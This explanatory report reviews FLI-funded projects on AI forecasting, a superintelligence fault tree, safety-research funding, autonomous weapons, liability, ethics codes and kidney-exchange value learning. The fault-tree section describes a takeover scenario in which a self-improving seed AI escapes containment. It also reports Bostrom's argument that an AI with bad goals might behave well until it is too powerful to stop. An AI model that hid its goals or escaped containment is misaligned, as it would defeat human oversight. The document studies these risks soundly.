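One of the two main reasons to be cautious about the forecasts is that 79% of the researchers did not reply. Those who replied had fewer citations on average than a sample of those who did not (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, and found that neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates respondents gave.

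Expertise in AI also may not help with forecasting it. In a long-running study of political forecasts, experts did worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Grace and colleagues replied that progress in many technologies has been fairly regular over long periods, and that averaging many forecasts usually improves them. But averaging cannot correct a mistake that most respondents share. The two definitions produced such different average dates that at least one must be badly wrong.

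### How the forecasts have held up

AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
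| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 date for full automation evidently comes from rounding 122 years to 120. The first forecast hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, after the release of ChatGPT. The gap has persisted, and the researchers still do not know why.

The 2016 respondents were far too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics. In September 2026, more than 30 years before their median forecast for AI proving publishable theorems, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that the company's AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The survey's milestone also requires AI to choose the theorems and prove them routinely, but the forecast for just matching the best students in the Putnam competition,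 a university mathematics contest, was 2050.

Forecasts for AI as a whole still vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, only 11 years earlier than in the 2016 forecast, even though the newer definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecaster from the previous year's exercise expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030.

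### A fault tree for superintelligence

Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, received a $100,000 grant for a different kind of forecast. He promised to model the steps by which people could build superintelligence, estimate how likely each step was and calculate how much various precautions would help.

The main result was *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017), in which Barrett and Baum acknowledge FLI's funding. They use a fault tree, a method engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The event at the top of the tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. In the scenario they model, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and gains enough power to dominate the world.

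The tree has two main branches. A superintelligence gains decisive power over humanity if:

- self-improving AI can become superintelligent at all;
- people build a seed AI;
- attempts to contain it fail.

It then acts unsafely if:

- people fail to give it safe goals;
- it does not develop safe goals on its own;
- nothing deters it from causing harm.

All six conditions must hold for the catastrophe to happen, so an "AND" gate joins them. The probability of the catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities, provided that each is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions affect one another. For example, building a seed AI earlier might make its growth slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to make its goals safe.

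Lower in the tree, some events can happen in several ways, and an "OR" gate joins the alternatives. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 minus the chance that none does.

The branch for building a seed AI contains both kinds of gate. One route is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, which requires three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. Suppose, with numbers invented for this example, that the steps have a 50%, 40% and 50% chance of success, each assuming the previous steps worked. The chance of completing this route is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. If the only other route is building a seed AI of a new design, with an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one seed AI is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%.

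The tree can also show what a precaution would achieve. Barrett and Baum consider review boards that could stop risky projects. If a board halved the chance of the final emulation step, the chance of a seed AI by that route would fall from 10% to 5%, but the overall chance would fall only from 28% to 24%. The board would help much more if it could also make the other route less likely.

Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use in some places. For example, people might be able to make an AI's goals safe either before it starts improving itself or while it does so, or they might have to succeed at both stages. If each stage had a hypothetical, independent 50% chance of failure, the overall chance of failure would be 25% in the first case and 75% in the second. Better estimates for each stage would not show which case applies.

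Barrett and Baum did not supply any probabilities, because many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Baum acknowledged in an interview (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Seth Baum*) that there are no past cases to count, because computers have never taken over the world. He and Barrett still supported adding probabilities, despite the objection that these would be guesses, which a formula would make look more exact than they are. They argued that uncertainty means "quantification should proceed carefully, not that it should not proceed". They also argued that the tree is useful without numbers, since it shows what would have to go wrong and where people could intervene.

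The reply is a good defence of the diagram but a weaker defence of any total calculated from it, because multiplying six uncertain numbers can produce almost any answer. A follow-up paper, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017), illustrates this by using the tree to compare the views of Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom argues that an AI with bad goals might behave well until it is too powerful to stop. Goertzel expects such an AI to give itself away first, because keeping up a deception is difficult. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values and whether it might develop them by itself.

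Baum and colleagues used different values for three of the six probabilities to reflect these disagreements and set the other three to 1. They found that the choice of expert could greatly change the estimated risk. But they described their estimates as "not rigorously justified" and meant mainly for illustration. Setting three probabilities to 1 assumes that people will build a superintelligence and that nothing will deter it, so the results are not estimates of the overall risk.

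FLI lists this comparison as a project under the grant, along with a document of about 100 pages that Baum's team planned to turn into a book. The grant produced the promised model, but the published probabilities were only illustrative.

### Deciding which safety work to fund

Owen Cotton-Barratt planned to model how much good extra money would do in different kinds of AI safety research. That depends partly on when human-level AI arrives. If it is five years away, researchers should probably concentrate on the most urgent problems with existing systems. If it is 30 years away, they have time to develop theory and train more people, but they may also spend years making one kind of system safe only for developers to switch to another. He planned to combine estimates of these possibilities, allow for diminishing returns, and use the results to recommend what funders and governments should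 support.

By September 2016, the project's preparatory work included a workshop talk, informal models and three short outlines of research topics for the Oxford–Cambridge strategy centre, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*. Cotton-Barratt had decided that the model should distinguish between futures in which one group gains a decisive advantage from AI and those in which none does. A colleague, Max Dalton, had built a mathematical model of how money and staff turn into research progress, but it worked better for technical research than for strategy, where results are harder to measure. The page does not list a finished version of the promised model or its recommendations.

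### Taxes, trading and jobs

Michael Webb's project, *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy*, was about a conflict in tax policy. As machines replace workers, more people need support from the state. But taxing the profits from automation to pay for that support may discourage investment and slow the progress that could make everyone richer.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 4% a year without a tax on automation, but by 3% with one. After 25 years it would produce about 267 units without the tax and 209 with it. A government that then spent a fifth of output on support could provide about 53 units if it had waited, but only 42 if it had taxed from the start. But if it had waited, workers who lost their jobs during those 25 years would have gone without that support until then. Webb's planned path of taxes and subsidies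 would have to balance these effects over the whole transition.

Michael Wellman's $200,000 project concerned financial trading, where software already made many decisions. Wellman planned to use simulations, which let researchers change one rule or one trader's strategy while keeping everything else the same. Researchers cannot do this on a real exchange, but the results of a simulation depend on how realistically the simulated traders behave.

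Moshe Vardi planned to hold the Washington summit on AI and work in spring 2017, with the Computing Research Association as sponsor. According to the Future of Life Institute, the summit was meant to bring technologists, economists, sociologists and humanists together with policymakers and the heads of funding agencies. Vardi wanted to put the subject on the national agenda and thought most media coverage of it was alarmist.

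## Autonomous weapons, legal liability and codes of ethics

The remaining five grants, worth about $759,000 in total, paid for work on control over autonomous systems, responsibility for the harm they cause, and the ethics of building them. Heather Roff's project on weapons had the most direct audience, the diplomats who had met in Geneva every year since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

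### Meaningful human control

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Kumar reports that Roff told FLI this definition is "problematic" because it is unclear whether a weapon that only detects a target has "selected" it. Autonomous weapons are also hard to distinguish from automated ones, which follow a fixed program. The idea of meaningful human control avoids some of these problems because diplomats can discuss how much control a commander must keep without first agreeing on which weapons are autonomous.

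Roff's partner, the British non-profit Article 36, coined the phrase. Article 36 (2016) describes itself as a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on some of these weapons.

In their April 2016 briefing for the Geneva delegates, Roff and Moyes started from two premises:

1. Most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control.
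2. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer signals it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

The second premise rules out treating any human involvement at all as enough. Roff and Moyes then set out what real control requires:

- **Suitable technology.** The weapon is predictable and reliable, and its operators can find out why it acted as it did.
- **Accurate information.** The user understands the intended result, how the weapon works and the surroundings in which it will operate.
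- **Timely action.** A person starts the weapon while the information is still current, and there is some way to intervene in time.
- **Accountability.** Identifiable people face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

Designers and trainers have to prepare for this control before a war, commanders exercise it during the fighting, and courts and armies enforce it afterwards.

Roff and Moyes's firmest demand in the briefing is that a person must judge each attack separately, at the level of the fighting itself. They inferred this from an addition to the Geneva Conventions that obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. Under their reading, a general's order for a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next without a new human order.

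But the law does not settle how large an attack can be. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy three tanks that scouts saw in a field ten minutes ago. The commander knows the place and can judge the danger to civilians. If the drone could instead search a whole province for two days and destroy any tank it found, an army might call that a single attack too, but the commander would know very little about where the later strikes would fall. Roff and Moyes thought it was not enough to require that autonomous weapons obey existing law, because an army could obey it on paper by stretching the meaning of "attack".

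Their own standard can also be interpreted loosely. They did not specify how predictable a weapon must be or how much information is sufficient, which they regarded as political choices. Where a weapon works too fast for people to intervene, they even allowed another machine to do so. A government could accept all their conditions and still disagree with the campaigners about most weapons.

Roff took a clearer position in a second paper that December. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) reports that Roff argued weapons able to learn would be unacceptable, because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects. The UN talks have since moved to a formal group of government experts. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to the treaty's 2026 review conference.

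Armed forces often respond to such worries by promising that a human will always be "in the loop". Roff thinks this phrase may be "hindering our ability to think about what's wrong with autonomous systems". People will always decide to use these weapons, so in that sense every one of them has a human in the loop, whether or not anyone judges the particular attack.

### The weapons dataset

In three years of talks, delegates usually mentioned only two or three existing weapons that seemed to be autonomous, such as Israel's Harpy. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for more information about what armies already had. Roff responded with a dataset of weapons from the largest manufacturers in the five leading arms exporters: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France.

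Roff and Moyes, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, a set of slides about the project, gave the number of systems as 256. Kumar's article of September 2016 put it at 284. For each system, Roff recorded about 20 capabilities, almost all as yes (1) or no (0). One exception was fire control, which had a scale from 0 to 4. Roff then combined the main capabilities into three indices:

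| Index | What it measures | Main capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving without help | Mobility, navigation, homing, persistence |
| Self-direction | Finding and choosing targets | Identifying targets, telling images of them apart, ranking them, acquiring them |
| Self-determination | Setting goals and adapting | Deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, planning, changing its own goals, learning |

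Each index is a weighted sum, scaled so that the highest possible score is 1. With equal weights, which simplify the real method, a missile that can move, navigate and home in on a target but lacks persistence would have three of the four mobility features:

self-mobility = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75

The weights affect the result. If homing counted double, the same missile would score 4/5, or 0.8.

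Roff found that most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but that few, if any, were capable of self-determination. Newer development focused less on hardware than on communication and better target identification. Roff expected armies to give weapons "more things and vaguer tasks", which would require more self-determination. These findings support the project's claim that autonomy in weapons was already a practical matter in 2016, though mostly as separate functions rather than as machines that set their own goals.

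The dataset relies on public information, and Roff and Moyes acknowledged that much of what people know about current capabilities is classified or speculative. A zero may therefore mean that a weapon lacks a capability or that its maker has kept it secret. This problem is probably worst for self-determination, where the newest and most sensitive work would appear. Yes-or-no coding also gives a crude target-recognition system the same mark as an excellent one. Choosing countries by their exports leaves out Israel, which makes one of the weapons that delegates mentioned most.

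Even so, by December 2016 Roff's project had published the promised framework and database, which Arizona State University hosted online.

### Who is liable when nobody foresaw the harm

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, studied what happens when control of autonomous weapons fails. In *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, Davey (2016) gives an imaginary example in which a country sends a robot to destroy an enemy force, hoping to spare its own soldiers. The robot cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and it kills dozens of people before the generals stop it.

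If a human soldier had done this, the same person would have caused the deaths, be answerable in court and deserve the blame. Asaro, in *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, separates three kinds of agency that normally go together:

- **Causal agency:** the robot fired the shots, so it caused the deaths.
- **Legal agency:** the robot is not a legal person, so no court can try it or make it pay damages.
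- **Moral agency:** the robot does not understand right and wrong, so it makes no sense to blame it.

Courts must therefore look for a responsible human. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander intended a war crime, but the commander meant to attack soldiers. The manufacturer may have a defence too. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) explains that product liability depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the harm. A court can ask whether the maker knew about the problem, whether a reasonable person would have expected it, or whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. If the robot kept learning after its release, the answer to all three may be no, because its behaviour came partly from data that the maker never saw.

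An army can sue its supplier over a faulty product, but Asaro points out that people wrongly targeted by a weapon in war have no real legal recourse. Their families therefore have little chance of compensation.

Outside war, victims can sue, and Asaro considers several ways to make sure that somebody pays:

- **Joint and several liability** lets a victim recover the full amount from any party that shares the blame. Suppose a bankrupt developer is 90% responsible for $1 million of damage and a large manufacturer is 10% responsible. The manufacturer must pay the whole million. To protect themselves, manufacturers would probably stop customers from modifying their products, which would hold back amateur and open-source developers.
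- **Strict liability** makes one party, usually the maker or owner, pay for any harm, however careful that party was. The law already treats the keeper of a tiger this way. Asaro feared that such large and uncertain costs would keep useful products off the market.
- **Insurance** spreads the cost, but insurers first need to estimate the risk, which is difficult if nobody can predict the system's behaviour.
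- **Prohibition** prevents the harm but also gives up the benefits.
- **A permissive approach** accepts the harm as a cost to society. Some victims would get nothing, and the public might turn against the technology.

Strict liability deals most directly with unforeseeable harm, because the victim need not prove that anyone could have predicted it. Asaro's objection to it is stronger for a small developer with an unusual product than for self-driving cars, which large companies can sell in great numbers and insurers can study. Volvo was already planning to accept this kind of liability.

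None of these schemes settles who deserves punishment for the civilian deaths. Asaro wanted to ban automated decisions to use lethal force and argued that commanders should have to show that they can control a weapon system before they use it.

Roff and Moyes had more confidence in existing law. If courts treat the weapon as a tool, not an agent, the people who use it remain responsible. Roff compared near-term autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly may be guilty of neglecting a duty. This comparison helps assign responsibility to a careless commander, but not to a careful one whose weapon does something nobody could have foreseen.

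Asaro thought the better solution was to rethink agency and responsibility altogether, but admitted that it was "not yet clear how this might work". The promised book was supposed to develop the theory and make recommendations for policymakers. *AI Researcher Peter Asaro* (Kumar, 2016) lists the liability paper, which acknowledges FLI funding, and several talks, but no book. The list dates from September 2016, so a book could have appeared later.

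### A code of ethics for AI researchers

At Oxford, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and the philosophers Peter Millican and Paula Boddington worked on the basis for a code of ethics for AI research. They planned to learn from medicine, where such codes are well established, and apply the lessons to medical AI, autonomous vehicles and automated trading.

The main result was Boddington's book *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which credits FLI in its preface. Boddington argues that professional codes assume professionals understand and control what they produce, which may not be true in AI. An AI developer can sometimes plead ignorance where an engineer whose building collapses cannot, because even a system's makers may not know how it reaches its decisions.

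Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge*, gives the example of software from Northpointe that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Boddington argues that developers who cannot guarantee control should at least be open about what they know, what they do not know and what the risks are.

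A more basic objection is that codes may do no good, or even make people behave worse. In 1931, the German interior ministry issued guidelines for medical research that required informed consent and prohibited experiments on the dying. Within years, doctors who knew about the guidelines took part in some of the worst medical atrocities in history. Boddington also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks. Voicing moral doubts made it easier for them to continue, because they could still think of themselves as good people. Signing a code might reassure a company's staff in the same way.

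Boddington replies that a code can still help if people do not treat it as a substitute for ethics. An institution has to build it into daily work, act on violations and protect those who report them. Boddington also wants people with different backgrounds to help write the code, and wants it to be regularly open to criticism and revision. This is a good answer for an organisation that wants to behave well but might slip into box-ticking. It helps less when the institution itself is corrupt, as in Germany, or when developers belong to no professional body that could discipline them.

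The team had promised a basis for a code rather than a finished code, and the book accordingly ends with suggestions for how to develop codes.

### Learning morality from surveys

At Duke University, Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tried to build moral judgment into AI systems by asking people about moral choices and using machine learning to find patterns in their answers. They wanted the systems to consider rights, promises and intentions as well as consequences.

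An early program correctly predicted people's moral ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 in 55% of cases. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, compares this with 20% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, since always choosing the most common rating would do better unless all five were equally common.

The team's most complete experiment was about kidney exchanges. Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible. Two or more such pairs can trade donors. Software looks for the set of trades that allows the most transplants, but sometimes several sets are equally good. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral judgments to break these ties:

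1. They asked 100 people to name features of patients that a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age came first (80 responses for, 10 against), followed by health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9).
2. They gave each feature two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. This made 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 imaginary patients.
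3. Another 289 people chose who should get a kidney in all 28 possible pairs of these patients, making 8,092 choices.
4. The researchers turned the choices into a score *p* for each patient, using a model in which the chance that someone prefers patient *i* to patient *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).
5. The software first found the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions with that number, it chose the one with the highest total score.

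Respondents chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that patient, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. The top-ranked patient scored 1, and the second-ranked patient, who differed only in having had cancer, scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people would prefer the first to the second 1 / (1 + 0.236) = 81% of the time.

The researchers then ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. Ordinary software found a match for about 62% of patients of every type. The new version matched about the same share overall, but it matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. Nearly all the difference was among pairs who were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

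When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, the results were nearly the same. This is reassuring because a score about four times as high does not show that saving one patient is four times as important as saving another.

Conitzer himself warned that a machine that learns morality from surveys could preserve the prejudices of its time. A survey a hundred years ago would have produced much more racist and sexist answers, and people a century from now may think just as badly of some of today's answers.

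Freedman and colleagues replied that designers can reduce bias by including only features that most people consider morally relevant. They left out race, for example, because most respondents did not think it an acceptable reason to favour a patient. This removes some prejudices that people reject on reflection, but it can leave hidden bias and cannot remove prejudices that most people endorse. Respondents put age first, perhaps partly because the researchers had used it as an example in their question, and 70-year-olds fared badly as a result. Later generations might consider that unjust too.

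The researchers did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They had recruited respondents through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and said that patients, donors and doctors should have a say in any real policy. The paper lists FLI's grant among several sources of funding. The journal version dates from 2020, but the team ran the surveys in 2016 and 2017 and presented the work at a conference in 2018, according to Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*.

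### The Hastings Center workshops

Wendell Wallach's project grew out of FLI's meeting in Puerto Rico, where Wallach, a Yale scholar of machine ethics, noticed how few attendees studied ethics for existing machines or accidents in complex systems. With Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and Gary Marchant, an expert on governing new technologies, he organised three two-day workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics think tank. Each had 20 to 25 participants.

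One aim was to connect researchers who wanted to give future superintelligent systems human values with those who had spent more than a decade trying to make ordinary robots and software sensitive to ethics. The two groups knew little of each other's work. The participants set aside autonomous weapons, unemployment and purely legal questions because other groups were already working on them.

The final report, edited by Wallach, in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, makes three main recommendations:

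- Governments, companies and laboratories should hold an international congress by November 2019 to set up a way of monitoring AI and finding gaps in its oversight.
- Universities should train people in AI, social science and ethics together, and funders should support many different approaches to building human values into machines.
- Funders should pay for detailed studies of AI in individual parts of the economy, starting with health care.

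The congress would turn to new laws only where technical solutions, industry standards and company procedures were not enough, since laws are hard to pass and change. Oversight would adapt more quickly this way, but it would rely heavily on voluntary rules, which, like codes of ethics, are hard to enforce. The report does call for some laws to protect rights, deter dangerous practices and punish the worst violations.

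The report describes the workshops' "major output" as their role in bringing about a worldwide AI safety community, but offers little support for this strong claim. It also acknowledges that their part in the field's growing understanding of the issues is "impossible to measure". Interest in AI safety was rising quickly at the time, and many other conferences were bringing the same fields together.

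Wallach had also promised two public symposia. The Hastings Center announced them for 4 December in *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, one at the Carnegie Council in New York and the other at Yale. A recording of the New York panel, with Wallach, Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi, appeared in the Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).
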